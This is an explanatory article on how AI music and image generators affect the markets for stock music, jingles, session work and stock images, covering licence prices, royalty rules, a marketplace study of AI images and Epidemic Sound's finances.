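# Generative AI and the market for stock music, jingles and session work

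## How stock music, jingles and session work are sold and paid for

Listeners seldom learn who made the stock music, jingles and session recordings they hear. Stock music is ready-made music that people license for videos, adverts, television programmes and shops. The trade also calls it production music or library music, and the companies that license it are called music libraries. A jingle is a short piece of music, often with singing, that identifies a brand in advertising. Session work is playing or singing on someone else's recording for a fee.

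AI music generators such as Suno and Udio can now turn a typed description into a background track, a sung jingle or a backing part within seconds, for a small subscription fee. Whether they are replacing the people who made such music for a living depends a good deal on who pays those people, for what, and when, which differs between stock music, jingles and session work.

### Who buys the music

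People who make online videos or corporate training films want a cheap track of the right mood and length that will not bring a copyright claim. Broadcasters need many cues (short passages of music in a programme), with rights that still hold when the programme is repeated or sold abroad. Shops need hours of unobtrusive music that they can legally play in public, and they care little which tracks they get.

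Advertisers need music that fits the pictures to the second and that no competitor is using at the same time. They also need permission for every country and medium in which the advert runs, and the price depends on those terms. *All the questions you were afraid to ask about using music*, by the law firm Osborne Clarke, puts licence fees for adverts at anywhere from a few hundred pounds to hundreds of thousands.

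A buyer can commission new music or license existing music. The magazine Sound on Sound treats composing to picture, which is a service for one client, as a separate discipline from sync licensing, which is the sale of pre-made music. A sync licence allows the buyer to set a piece of music to moving pictures in return for a sync fee.

### A library track

Composers write and record library tracks before any buyer has asked for them, often at their own expense. One library offered a British composer no upfront payment and only the writer's share of royalties, while the library would keep the publisher's share. The composer asked PCAM, the British trade body for people who write music for advertising and other media, about the offer. Tony Satchell, who answers members' questions in PCAM's *Helpdesk Q&As Volume 5* (2025), said he would not have signed it and would want a quarter of the publishing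 rights from any library that paid nothing up front.

The track earns its first money when somebody licenses it. PRS for Music is the UK's collecting society for songwriters and composers, meaning that it collects their royalties and pays them out. It also sells licences at fixed prices for more than 250 music libraries, with over a million tracks between them. PRS for Music's *2025 Rate card* (2025) has these prices, before tax:

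| Use of one track | Territory | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast without a sponsor | Worldwide | £12 |
| Internal company video | Worldwide | £99 |
| Online video for entertainment | Worldwide | £150 |
| Online advert | UK and Ireland | £570 |
| Television advert | UK and Ireland | £2,625 |
| Advert in all media | UK and Ireland | £4,688 |
| Advert in all media | Worldwide | £13,275 |

Each licence lasts for the life of the production, so a video can stay online for ten years on one payment of £150. The composer's share of the fee depends on the contract. One agency offered another British composer 65 percent on unused tracks it wanted to place. Many libraries sell subscriptions instead, usually with a royalty-free licence, so the buyer owes nothing extra per use. They either share part of the subscription income among their composers or buy the tracks outright.

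Music used on television earns a second payment, because broadcasters pay collecting societies for the right to air it, often as a yearly sum that does not depend on how many tracks they play. PRS for Music's *Local TV licence* costs a British local channel between £4,851 and £24,251 in 2026, depending on how many people the channel can reach. Half of the royalties from a work normally go to its writer and half to its publisher, though the two can agree on a split that favours the writer (PCAM, 2023). A separate society, PPL, collects for record companies and performers, according to the British government's guide *Licences to use music on television*. A cheap library track can therefore keep earning royalties for years if the programme is repeated.

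### A commissioned jingle

An advertiser that wants custom music usually works through an advertising agency, which asks composers or music companies for demos. Satchell put the going rate for a demo at £400 to £1,500 and described demos as loss leaders. A composer who does not win the job is paid only the demo fee.

The winning composer quotes for the finished piece in three parts. The production fee pays for the studio, the players and singers, and the time the composer spends recording. The composition fee pays for the creative work, and British composers charge between £1,500 and £6,000. The licence fee pays for use, normally for one year. PCAM recommends setting it as a percentage of the composition fee, and the percentage rises with the number of countries and media the client wants. A year of worldwide internet use comes to 600 percent, so a composer charging a £4,000 composition fee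 would ask for another £24,000.

Most clients probably pay much less than that. Satchell's estimates for a whole British commercial are lower but inconsistent, at £8,000 to £15,000 in one answer and £15,000 to £25,000 for television and internet in another. PCAM's *Helpdesk Volume 1* (2021) gave an average of about £15,000, so the guide price shows no clear trend over four years. These figures are all advice from a body that wants composers to charge more, not records of sales.

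One composer described a job for which a household brand paid £5,000 for production and £12,000 for three months of television and internet use in the UK, Ireland and the United States. When the brand wanted another year in the UK, the composer asked for £8,000 to £10,000 and got £6,000. Another composer, who had stopped pursuing agencies and took jobs through music companies instead, was used to briefs that gave only two figures, £200 for the demo and £6,000 for usage.

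Composers normally keep the copyright. The standard contract approved by PCAM (2014) and the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising gives the agency a licence for stated uses. But clients often ask for a buyout, in which the composer accepts a single payment and gives up later income from the work. PCAM (2026) printed Satchell's reply to a composer whom a drug company had asked for a buyout of a three-second jingle. Satchell had never agreed to a buyout in over forty years and would want more than £500,000 even to consider this one.

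### A studio session

Session players are paid for their time. The American Federation of Musicians' *Sound Recording Labor Agreement Musician Packet* (2026) lists a union scale for the United States and Canada that starts at $488.29 for a three-hour session, from which the employer may use at most 15 minutes of music. The group's leader earns double, as does a musician who plays alone. A player who records a second part on top of the first earns the fee again. The employer also pays 14.09 percent into a pension fund in the United States. On projects with approved low budgets, the three-hour fee drops to $274.32.

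British rates are lower. The minimum for a pop session was £130 until the record labels and the Musicians' Union agreed on £182, the BBC reported in *Record labels agree to boost 'insulting' musicians' pay*. The new rate took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to every recording session in the UK, according to *Targeted support now available for UK catalogue artists, songwriters and session musicians* by the BPI, the labels' trade body.

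Some session work continues to generate payments after the recording is made. If a label lets another artist sample a recording made under the American agreement, it must normally pay $400 for the first sample into a fund for musicians. Other funds receive money from sales and streams. In Britain, session players receive royalties when radio and television stations play their recordings, but the BBC notes that they get no equivalent from streaming.

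In the US, adverts have their own pay scale. The AFM Local 47's *Commercial Announcements Scale Summary*, from the union's Los Angeles branch, gives an ordinary player $37.69 for the first 13 weeks an advert is used and $99.76 for each further 13 weeks. An advert that ran for a year would add about $337 to the original session fee. The Canadian Federation of Musicians' *Broadcast and Non-Broadcast Media Agreements* also give players the fee for a one-hour session when an advertiser puts an old recording into a jingle.

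Such agreements help only the people who work under them. A British singer recorded a demo for about £250 and later found the finished advert online with her voice in it. Nobody had discussed a further fee with her. When she complained, the producers offered £875, but PCAM's adviser suspected they owed her £3,000 to £5,000.

### What a generator sells

A music generator produces a complete, mixed recording with instruments and voices, so the user doesn't have to pay a composer, musicians or a studio.

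Suno's terms grant more limited rights than a PCAM contract. Chris Green, a composer on PCAM's committee and a severe critic of Suno, reviewed the 2026 terms for PCAM's newsletter. On Green's reading, users of the free plan may not earn money from what they generate, while subscribers, who pay $10 or $30 a month, may use it commercially. The terms also assign subscribers ownership of the output, but Suno does not promise that any copyright exists in it.

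Green concludes that subscribers pay for "owning nothing". That is roughly right for the United States, where an appeals court ruled in March 2025 that a work needs a human author to have copyright. It is less certain in Britain, where the law treats whoever made the arrangements necessary for creating computer-generated music as its author. In Green's view, which is not a legal ruling, training on unlicensed music breaks the link between that person and the music.

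A person with a cooking channel needs only permission to use a generated track, but a brand might have no way to stop a rival from copying its generated jingle. The user also gives up the later income that a composer would expect. Green reports that PRS refuses to register fully AI-generated works, so they earn no broadcast royalties through PRS.

That rule applies to fully AI-generated tracks, whose audio comes entirely from a generator. In an AI-assisted track, a person has written, played or sung some of the music and used AI for the rest, perhaps for a drum part or a rough vocal. The North American collecting societies ASCAP, BMI and SOCAN accept partly generated works, a policy that Kropf's *The PROs Say Yes to AI Music. Should You?* discusses for library composers. Streaming services disagree about how useful this distinction is. *Sound check the future of music*, by the law firm Bird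 & Bird, reports that Deezer labels music it judges to be entirely generated, while Spotify holds that AI use is a matter of degree and refuses to sort every song into one of two categories.

Using AI to assist one musician can also take work from another. A jingle writer who generates the backing vocals still collects the composition and licence fees, but the singer who would have been hired loses a session fee of £250 to £350, on PCAM's figures.

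### Switching, new use and the royalty pool

Generators can affect musicians' income in three ways that people easily confuse.

Some buyers use AI to generate music they would otherwise have licensed or commissioned, which displaces income that would have gone to people. When a company generates a track for its staff video instead of paying £99 for one from a library, the library and the composer lose that sale. When an agency generates a jingle instead of commissioning one, the composer loses several thousand pounds, the players lose their session fees, and any future royalties are lost too.

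Some people who generate music would not otherwise have bought any. A teacher might add a theme tune to a class video, or a garage might add a song to a local radio advert that would have had only a voice. These uses take no income from musicians because they replace no sale. The number of generated tracks is therefore a poor guide to harm, since a million tracks could replace a million sales or none, depending on what their users would otherwise have done.

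AI tracks can reduce musicians' streaming income even if no buyer switches to AI music. A streaming service divides a pool of money among recordings, usually by their share of all streams, so when AI tracks collect some of the streams, every other recording gets a little less. The musicians affected are different from those who lose work when buyers switch. A library composer who also releases tracks on streaming services loses income directly, while a British session player with no streaming royalty loses nothing from the pool and depends on whether producers keep booking.

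A local broadcast channel that replaces a library cue with a generated one still owes PRS the same annual fee. The cue's composer loses a royalty, but PRS does not register the generated track, so the money should go to its other members. Composers as a group would lose only if the channel used so little registered music that it could drop the licence or negotiate a cheaper one.

### Why falling income does not prove displacement

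Fees for advertising music were already falling before Suno and Udio released anything to the public, so the incomes of composers who write it would have fallen even without music generators. At a committee meeting in February 2023, PCAM's chair, Paul Reynolds, spoke of "the decimation of the value of work". Members reported briefs for original music with budgets below the price of a library track, and agencies were choosing library music over commissions. The committee suspected that the causes were digital technology, AI and the pandemic, which had put many experienced agency producers out of work.

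Other causes have emerged since. PCAM (2025) expected the consolidation of the advertising group Omnicom to change the number of briefs and their budgets, and a few months later it warned members that television advertising budgets might be tightening. When several studios closed in the spring of 2026, Reynolds blamed rents and business rates rather than AI. That is one well-placed person's opinion, and no one has measured the causes. The move to streaming has also reduced royalties. PRS lacks data on what dedicated streaming platforms play, so it has not been paying composers for adverts on them.

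The causes of changes in list prices are also hard to identify. Under the 2025 rate card, independent television producers paid £214 for a single library track with worldwide rights. Under PRS for Music's *Independent Production Companies (IPC) licence*, the price is £70 in 2026, while the price per episode in a series deal has stayed at £250. A composer whose tracks sell singly to these producers would see licence fees fall by two thirds without losing a customer. The cut may be a response to cheap generated music or to rival libraries with cheap subscriptions, but we can't tell which from the price alone. In American adverts, the problem has been fees that didn't rise. In August 2025, after years of inflation, XR Extreme Reach (2025), a company that handles payments for commercials, still listed the 2019–20 reuse fees for musicians as current.

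Income can also rise while work declines. A British pop player on the minimum rate could have lost a quarter of their bookings in 2026 and still earned 5 percent more than the year before, because the rate rose by 40 percent.

Economists often deal with this problem through difference-in-differences. They compare the change in a group exposed to the new technology with the change over the same period in a similar, unexposed group, and treat the gap as the effect. If income fell by 20 percent for jingle writers and by 12 percent for comparable composers whom generators could not yet replace, the estimated effect would be a loss of 8 percentage points, assuming the two groups' incomes would otherwise have moved together.

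## AI images on a stock marketplace: sellers, sales and variety

Some of the most direct evidence on what happens when AI work enters a stock catalogue concerns images, not music. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied a large website that sells stock photographs and illustrations and that decided in December 2022 to accept AI images. They could observe what sellers uploaded and whether it sold, before and after AI images arrived. The site kept part of its catalogue closed to AI, which gave them a comparison group.

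Goldberg has since revised the figures. The abstract of a May 2026 talk, published in the Ryan Institute's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026), has new estimates that mostly agree with the 2025 draft on human sellers but differ on sales and variety.

### The marketplace

The website, which the researchers don't name, offers almost half a billion images and videos. Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, quotes Goldberg as saying most sellers are individuals or firms of two or three people, though some larger firms represent many photographers. The buyers are businesses, bloggers and journalists who need a picture for an article or a pamphlet.

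Buyers pay a monthly subscription for a set number of images. Every image costs the same, and the seller receives 33 percent of the net price, so a $30 plan with ten images brings the seller of each image $1. The website kept this system when it started accepting AI images, so the study can't show how AI affects prices.

The new policy required sellers to label any image made wholly or partly with AI. The website suspended the accounts of sellers who lied and removed all their images. Sellers also could not use AI for images that featured real brands or were meant for news, because of worries about copyright.

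### How the comparison works

Goldberg and Lam treated each search keyword as a separate market. They collected 1,841 keywords with about 3.3 million images from 62,000 sellers. Of these, 395 keywords were brand names such as Starbucks and Chanel, where the ban on AI applied. The others were ordinary terms such as "tennis ball" or "road rage".

They then used difference-in-differences, with the brand keywords as the unexposed group. This removes the effects of permanent differences between keywords and of anything that affected the whole website in a given month. They estimated the effect separately for the first six months after the announcement, when the policy was not yet in effect, and for the seventh month onward.

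The draft's estimates are in logarithms. The estimate for new uploads is 0.786, so uploads were higher by a factor of e to the power of 0.786, or 2.19, which is an increase of 119 percent. The draft's introduction gives 78 percent, as does Waikar, because it treats the logarithmic figure as a percentage. The figure of 39 percent for sales has the same error and should be 48 percent.

### More images, fewer human sellers

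The table shows both sets of estimates, with those from the 2025 draft converted to ordinary percentages. "Human-made" means the seller declared no use of AI. A real photograph with an AI-generated background counts as an AI image.

| Monthly effect of admitting AI images | 2025 draft | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| New images, all | +119% | +136% |
| New images, human-made | −20% | −15% |
| Active sellers, all | +89% | +47% |
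| Active sellers of human-made images | −22% | −29% |
| Images sold, all | +48% | +82% |
| Images sold, human-made | −32% | −28% |

After the change, AI images made up 36 percent of new uploads under the keywords where they were allowed. Buyers chose them even though image generators were then notorious for mangled hands.

In their 2025 draft, Goldberg and Lam found that the share of new human-made images that were bought fell by 5.6 percentage points, even though the images' estimated quality had risen slightly. Buyers were evidently picking AI images over human-made ones that they would otherwise have bought, so sales of human-made images did not fall merely because people uploaded fewer of them.

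The 29 percent fall in human sellers is harder to interpret. It is not the share of photographers who lost their living, because a photographer can drop out of the count without losing any business. This happens when a photographer takes up Midjourney and stops uploading photographs, or stops selling pictures of tennis balls but still sells pictures of dogs.

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a Japanese website where artists post anime and manga pictures. Fewer than 0.5 percent of the artists already there adopted AI in the months after a strong anime image generator appeared in October 2022, so most of those posting AI images were presumably newcomers. But Pixiv's artists were often fans who enjoyed drawing, and businesses that sell stock images might be more willing to switch to AI.

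Some sellers withdrew before they faced any AI competition on the website. In the six months between the policy's announcement and its start, uploads of human-made images fell by 14 percent and the number of uploaders by 16 percent. Goldberg and Lam attribute this to distaste for the policy. In sellers' forums they found complaints ("how can we compete?") but nobody announcing that they were quitting. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which photographers uploaded less once their pictures had been used to train AI, so protest is a plausible motive. Alternatively, buyers may already have begun generating ordinary images elsewhere, which they could not safely do with images of brands.

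Sellers who stayed may have done tolerably well on average. In the 2026 figures, sales of human-made images and the number of people selling them fell by nearly the same percentage, which would leave sales per remaining seller about the same. But a smaller group was taking a larger share of those sales. Goldberg and Lam's index of sales concentration, which reaches 10,000 when one seller has the whole market, rose by 539 points among human-made images, from an average of about 1,400.

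Human sellers lost most in the crowded categories. Sales of human-made work fell by 38 percent under keywords that had more than 374 images before the change, compared with 23 percent under keywords with fewer images. The abstract of the 2025 draft nevertheless warns that niche markets are "particularly at risk". AI did take a larger share of niche markets, because AI uploads grew fastest there, but many of those images seem to have added to the selection without replacing human work.

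Uploads of human-made images fell by 17 percent where the pictures were mainly of people and by 23 percent elsewhere. Sellers must supply a signed release from anyone recognisable in a picture, and the researchers suspect that this requirement gave photographers with real models an advantage.

### How far to trust the sales figures

The estimated fall in sales of human-made images is much more robust than the estimated growth in total sales. The researchers knew whether an image had ever sold, but not when or how many times. For their main estimate, they assumed that every image that sold did so in the month it was uploaded. When they instead spread the sales over later months, using a pattern from a smaller sample, the growth in total sales shrank from 48 to 13 percent, while the fall for human-made images changed only from 32 to 34 percent.

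Counting each image once can also make sales appear to grow when they haven't. Suppose buyers download 1,000 images a month, and a larger catalogue leads them to spread these downloads over 900 different images instead of 700. The measure would rise by 29 percent even though total downloads hadn't changed. Goldberg and Lam reply that buyers want images others haven't used, so few images sell twice, and that 73 percent of the images in their data had never sold. This reply is more convincing for obscure images than for popular ones.

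The comparison group also has problems. Before the change, buyers bought 82 percent of new images under the brand keywords but only 24 percent under the ordinary ones, so the two markets were very different, even if their trends had been similar. Sellers may also have responded to AI by moving from ordinary subjects, such as tennis balls, to branded ones, such as Starbucks cups, which would make the damage under ordinary keywords look worse than it was. When the researchers matched keywords that had similar numbers of sellers, uploads and sales beforehand, sales of human-made images fell by 38 percent and total sales rose by 26 percent.

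### Why sales can grow while sellers do worse

Goldberg and Lam built a simple economic model to explain how these results fit together. Each potential seller can make one image, with or without AI, or stay out of the market. Some people can make images cheaply without AI, and others can do so cheaply with it. Buyers decide whether to visit the website, and a large catalogue of good images attracts more of them. Each visitor looks at one randomly chosen image and buys it if it suits them well enough.

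A seller's expected income per image is then the fixed price times the number of visitors per image times the chance that a visitor who sees the image buys it. People enter the market as long as this exceeds the cost of making the image. If a website with 100 images and 50 visitors grows to 220 images and 80 visitors, total sales should rise by 60 percent, but each image gets 0.36 visits instead of 0.5. A photographer whose costs haven't changed may no longer break even.

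The outcome depends on how much cheaper AI images are to make and how much buyers like them. If AI images are cheap and bad, they fill the catalogue until buyers stay away and sales fall for everyone. If they are cheap and slightly better than the rest, more buyers come, but the number of images grows faster than the number of buyers. If they are much better, everyone still in the market sells more, but human sellers may leave it entirely. Goldberg and Lam classify the website they studied as a growing market with fierce competition, because total sales rose while the share of images that sold fell.

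The model leaves out buyers who make their own images. The researchers thought this was unlikely to matter much, because buyers go to a stock website for images that come from a reputable source and carry little copyright risk.

### Quality, variety and what buyers gained

Goldberg and Lam measured quality by training software on images from before the change to predict which would sell. Its predictions scored 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. By this measure, new images improved slightly after AI arrived, and so did the human-made ones, which suggests that the weaker photographers had left. In the 2026 version, the improvement is 10 percent overall and 2 percent for human-made images. The measure is based on resemblance to what used to sell, so a bland image could score very well.

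The researchers measured variety by turning each image into a list of numbers that represents its content, so that similar pictures have similar numbers. In the 2025 draft, new images lay somewhat further from the old average for their keyword and were more spread out, so the researchers concluded that AI had added variety. The Ryan Institute abstract, however, describes AI images as heavily concentrated among certain kinds of picture, "potentially limiting the value of these images to the market", while human sellers moved into niches. Kim and colleagues report that the Pixiv illustrators most exposed to AI similarly avoided the subjects that AI users favoured and drew characters from a wider range of series.

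Buyers probably gained, because they had more images to choose from at the same price and bought some of the new ones. Nobody has calculated how much they gained. Goldberg and Lam did not fully estimate buyers' welfare, and they note that the large number of AI images could make good human-made ones harder to find.

### Other evidence from stock images

PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports a count by the stock photographer Robert Kneschke. He found 8.5 million AI images on Adobe Stock in May 2023, or 2.5 percent of the catalogue. By April 2025 there were 313 million, almost half of the catalogue, alongside 342 million other images. Kneschke counted uploads, and most stock images never sell.

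Early sellers of AI images did well. Stock Performer, a website that photographers use to track their sales, found in 2023 that the average AI image on Adobe Stock earned 17 cents a month, compared with 3.75 cents for the average file of any kind (PetaPixel, *AI Images Are Outperforming Photos on Adobe Stock*, 2023). The comparison favours AI because its images were all new, while the rest of the catalogue included many years of old pictures.

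Sellers cannot have kept earning 17 cents a month per image. At that rate, 313 million images would earn them about $640 million a year. On a call in March 2026, Adobe's chief executive, Shantanu Narayen, put the company's entire stock business at about $450 million, presumably in yearly revenue, according to MarketBeat. Managers said on the same call that this business was declining faster than they had expected.

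This decline suggests that the bigger threat may be buyers leaving. Oninvest reports that Shutterstock, one of Adobe's main rivals, had 459,000 subscribers at the end of 2024, 13 percent fewer than a year earlier and 22 percent fewer than in 2022. Neither company's figures show why customers left, and some may have gone to cheaper image websites. But a stock website is unlikely to keep growing through AI uploads if its customers learn to generate the same pictures themselves.

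Adobe pays a discretionary bonus to Adobe Stock sellers whose work it considered for training its image generator, Firefly. According to Adobe, the September 2026 payment depended on how many such files a seller had and how often buyers had licensed them over the preceding year. A photographer who loses sales to AI will therefore tend to get a smaller bonus.

On Pixiv, where artists earn from subscriptions and commissions instead of licences, the effects were smaller. Kim and colleagues compared illustrators with comic artists, whose work was harder for AI to generate because a character has to look the same in every panel. Illustrators cut their uploads by 10.1 percent relative to comic artists, and those who linked to sites selling their work cut theirs by 14.3 percent. Their pictures also received fewer bookmarks, which matters to artists who rely on attention to gain paying subscribers.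 The most prolific 1 percent cut back disproportionately, so studies that follow only busy or popular artists may exaggerate the damage.

### From images to music

A buyer can judge hundreds of pictures from their thumbnails in a few minutes, but playing only the first half-minute of 20 tracks takes ten. A large influx of AI tracks would therefore add more to a buyer's search time than a similar influx of images, and in Goldberg and Lam's model that makes buyers more likely to give up on the catalogue. Libraries can help by having editors choose which tracks to promote, though this would favour composers the editors already know. Slow searching also makes AI generators more tempting, since describing a track is quicker than looking for one. The growth in total sales seen with images is therefore less likely to carry over to music than the fall in sales of human-made work.

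Viewers look straight at a picture, and an extra finger can ruin it. Sellers on the image website's forums advised each other to inspect AI images at two or three times their normal size before uploading them. Few people listen that closely to music playing under a voiceover. AI images have also done well where performance is easy to measure. In a field test by Hartmann, Exner and Domdey (2025), the best AI banner advert drew 50 percent more clicks than a professional stock photograph. Buyers of plain background music should therefore accept AI at least as readily as image buyers did. Composers who write in the most common moods are probably most at risk, like the photographers in crowded categories. These expectations apply much less to a track that an editor must cut to fit a scene, or to one that a client wants because of who is playing.

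Image sellers on the website earned a fixed amount for each image a subscriber used, so their income fell roughly in line with their sales. A composer's income could fall faster. Some music libraries share part of their subscription revenue among composers, and if they divide it by downloads, AI tracks can dilute it as they do a streaming service's royalty pool. For example, if a library divides £100,000 among 100,000 downloads and subscribers then download another 50,000 AI tracks for the same subscription, the payment for each download drops from £1 to 67p. Libraries that sell single tracks can also cut their prices, which the image website did not do. Composers who sold their tracks outright have already been paid, but fewer libraries may be willing to buy their next ones.

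Composers earn royalties when television channels air their work, but stock photographers have no equivalent income. PRS refuses to register fully AI-generated tracks, so a library that supplies one to a British broadcaster gives up both its own half of the royalties and the composer's. Libraries that depend on television income therefore have a reason to keep using human composers that image websites never had. This makes the image results a better guide to music for online videos and company films, where the licence fee is often the only income, than to music for television.

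AI images competed with photographs on the website because its managers allowed them, and a strict labelling rule helped buyers tell the two apart. A music library that bans AI tracks puts its composers in the position of the photographers under "Starbucks", who faced no AI rivals in the same catalogue. But the buyers of those photographs had few alternatives, since a generated picture of a real brand carries legal risks. Someone who wants two minutes of calm piano can get it from Suno for $10 a month, whatever the library's rules are.

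## Stock music libraries: prices, revenue and the forecast of a 60 percent AI share

A subscription to a music library costs only a few dollars a month more than a subscription to a music generator. Libraries made stock music cheap years ago by offering unlimited downloads for a monthly fee, so a customer who switches to AI now saves little. Any harm to composers is therefore more likely to show in what libraries buy from them and how much they pay than in what libraries charge subscribers.

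### The cost of music for four videos a month

PremiumBeat's *Single Track Licenses* listed a price of $49 a track for online client work in June 2024, so someone who makes four client videos a month, with one track in each, would pay $196 a month. StockMusic.net's *Pricing* listed single tracks at $39.95 in April 2026 and unlimited downloads at $16 a month. Artlist had a plan for music and sound effects from $9.99 a month in late November 2026. Epidemic Sound charged $16.99 a month in April 2025 for a plan that covers client work, and Monetai's *Epidemic Sound Pricing* (2026) lists the same price a year later. Suno's cheapest plan with commercial rights costs $8 a month, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month*.

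| Source of the music | List price | Monthly cost for four videos |
|---|---|---|
| PremiumBeat, single tracks | $49 a track | $196.00 |
| StockMusic.net, single tracks | $39.95 a track | $159.80 |
| Epidemic Sound, commercial plan | $16.99 a month | $16.99 |
| StockMusic.net, unlimited downloads | $16 a month | $16.00 |
| Artlist, AI tools including music | $11.99 a month | $11.99 |
| Artlist, music and sound effects | From $9.99 a month | From $9.99 |
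| Suno Pro | $8 a month | $8.00 |

The subscription prices are for annual billing. Monthly billing costs more, for example $14.99 for Artlist's music plan and $10 for Suno.

A StockMusic.net customer who moves from single tracks to the subscription saves about $144 a month. Moving from that subscription to Suno saves another $8. British buyers who still license single tracks at PRS for Music's prices could save much more, since music for four online videos would cost them £600.

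These plans give different rights. Epidemic Sound's *Take your content to the next level with the Pro plan* allows online adverts and client work but excludes cinema, television programmes and television adverts. Companies that make more than $10 million a year need a more expensive plan. Customers who cancel can leave their old videos online but can't use the music in new ones. The cheapest library plans, such as the $9.99 plan in PremiumBeat's *Unlimited Music and SFX Subscriptions*, often cover only a person's own channel. People with paying clients therefore save more by switching to Suno than hobbyists do.

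For freelancers, a $9 monthly subscription is small compared with the value of the time they spend choosing music. Epidemic Sound's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) estimates that adding music and sound to a video of one to three minutes takes up to five hours. The company has a reason to pick a high figure because it sells a tool, Studio, that shortens this work, but even one hour of most freelancers' time is worth more than the subscription. Studio analyses an uploaded video and assembles a draft soundtrack from the library's tracks within seconds. Suno's latest models can also start from a video, as its chief executive, Shulman (2026), explains in *Introducing v6*, and users can ask in plain language for a change to one section of a song.

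Some generators cost nothing. Adobe's *Content creation* describes a free Firefly plan that allows a limited number of images, videos and audio clips each day. Paid plans started at $9.99 a month in June 2026. A free generator could take more business from libraries than its quality alone would suggest, because people already using it for pictures don't have to open another website to look for music.

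### Suno's download limits

Until September 2026, Suno's paying subscribers could download as many songs as they liked. *Start making music for free* advertised up to 500 songs a month on the $8 Pro plan and 2,000 on the $24 Premier plan. From 3 September, *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) limits downloads to 20 a month on Pro and 60 on Premier. Free users get seven downloads in total, for personal use only.

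A Pro subscriber who uses the whole allowance now pays 40 cents a song, up from 1.6 cents. But someone who makes four videos a month won't notice, because they can still generate many songs, listen to them on Suno and download the four they like. According to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ* (2026), a song and its separate instrument parts count as one download, and unused downloads expire at the end of the month.

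Frequent publishers may now find a library cheaper than Suno. A person who posts a video every day needs about 30 tracks a month, which is more than Suno's Pro plan allows. Suno's Premier plan would cost $24, compared with $16.99 for unlimited downloads from Epidemic Sound. They could also buy extra downloads from Suno.

The limits should most affect people who export music in bulk, the group Suno said it wanted to stop. Downloading 1,000 generated tracks to stock a new library would take 50 months on the Pro plan or 17 months on Premier. However, Premier subscribers can still download without limit from Suno Studio, the company's production software, so they may be able to avoid the cap.

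Udio went further and disabled downloads altogether after settling a lawsuit with Universal Music Group in October 2025, Music Business Worldwide reports. Video makers can therefore no longer use it in place of a stock music library. Forecasts from 2024, when both services let users download their songs freely, did not account for such restrictions.

### Most of the price fall came before generators

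Stock music was cheap before Suno existed. In June 2017 the marketplace AudioJungle advertised "Royalty free music and audio tracks from $1". Meta has offered people who post on its platforms a free collection of music and sounds since 2017, according to the consultancy PMP Strategy, which later wrote the best-known forecast of AI's effect on musicians.

Subscriptions cut the cost much further for regular users. At StockMusic.net's current prices, a subscription is 90 percent cheaper than single licences for someone who needs four tracks a month, a difference that has nothing to do with AI. Subscribers pay the same fee whether they use five tracks or fifty, so each additional track is free and an AI generator can't undercut it.

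Subscription prices have changed little since 2024. An affiliate review, *Epidemic Sound vs. Artlist 2024* (2024), put Epidemic Sound's personal plan at $9 a month and its commercial plan at $19, both with annual billing. By April 2025 the personal plan had risen to $9.99 and the commercial plan had fallen to $16.99. Artlist's cheapest plan cost $9.99 in the 2024 review and still started at that price in November 2026. Its commercial music plan cost $199 a year in 2024, and Artlist's *Select the right plan to cover your creative needs* listed it at the equivalent $16.58 a month in February 2025.

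The starting point comes from an affiliate review, which is a weak source, and it is a little late because Suno was already available by April 2024. But these figures would show any large fall in subscription prices.

Generators could still be holding prices down, since libraries might otherwise have charged more by now, especially after several years of inflation. Libraries have also added features at the same price. Epidemic Sound's Pro plan, for example, now includes 250,000 credits a month for AI voiceovers. A customer who would otherwise have bought a voiceover subscription elsewhere gets a discount that does not appear in the list price.

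Single-track prices have more room to fall. PRS for Music has made the clearest cut so far, for independent television producers, though its cause is unknown. By June 2024 PremiumBeat had introduced a $29 licence for personal videos, below its usual $49, but it introduced a $999 licence for businesses at the same time. That looks more like charging each kind of customer what they will pay than a general price cut.

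### Epidemic Sound's revenue

Epidemic Sound, a Swedish library with more than 55,000 tracks, publishes annual accounts, so its business is easier to follow than that of most rivals. It reported that revenue grew by 29 percent in 2024. In 2025 revenue fell by 5 percent to 1,828 million Swedish kronor (roughly €165 million), according to the company's *Epidemic Group publishes 2025 Annual and Sustainability Report* (2026). At constant exchange rates, it rose by 3 percent.

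Sara Börsvik, the interim chief executive, admitted that revenue was below expectations. She attributed the year's weak finances to a stronger krona, heavy investment, and a change in how one large platform, identified in the annual report as YouTube, shares out royalties for music used without a licence. She did not cite competition from AI, although the report lists generative AI competitors among the company's strategic risks.

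This explanation is incomplete. Investment reduces profit, not revenue, and the 3 percent growth figure already excludes the effect of the krona, so the YouTube change would have to account for most of the slowdown from 29 percent. The 29 percent figure, for 2024, isn't adjusted for exchange rates, so the two are not perfectly comparable. The company says its subscription revenue grew, which suggests that any customers it lost to generators were too few to cancel out new ones.

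Growth then recovered. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was 948 million kronor, 10 percent more than a year earlier at constant exchange rates, and growth reached 14 percent in the second quarter. These figures are unaudited. Growth also looks stronger because the second quarter of 2025 was unusually weak, with revenue of 430 million kronor, down from 479 million in the first quarter. Reported revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 3 percent higher than in the second half of 2025.

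Some of the growth may also come from outside music licensing, because Epidemic Sound bought a company that makes social media adverts in December 2025 and an AI video company in the second quarter of 2026. But it says that sales to both individual creators and businesses grew. Individual creators should be the customers most likely to switch to an $8 generator, so their growing spending is evidence against a mass departure.

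### What libraries spend on music and on AI

As Epidemic Sound recovered, its spending on new music fell from 115 million kronor in 2024 to 111 million in 2025. Over the same period, the development spending it recorded as an asset rose from 36 million to 61 million kronor. These figures exclude the royalties it shares with composers.

The library buys tracks from composers for an upfront payment and owns all the rights. It also offers them half the royalties, and its tracks get more than 20 billion streams a year. AI could therefore reduce its composers' income in two ways. The library needs fewer new tracks if subscribers switch to AI generators, and its old tracks earn less if AI tracks dilute the royalty pool. The second risk is considerable because the group also runs a mood music label, and people who play music to sleep or study may not care who made it.

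In September 2025, Epidemic Sound launched Adapt, an AI tool that lets customers alter existing tracks. The company set aside a bonus pool of $1 million, about half a percent of its annual revenue, for composers whose tracks are altered. Because Adapt works on human-made recordings, the original composer remains part of the transaction, but customers who can alter existing tracks have less need for new ones.

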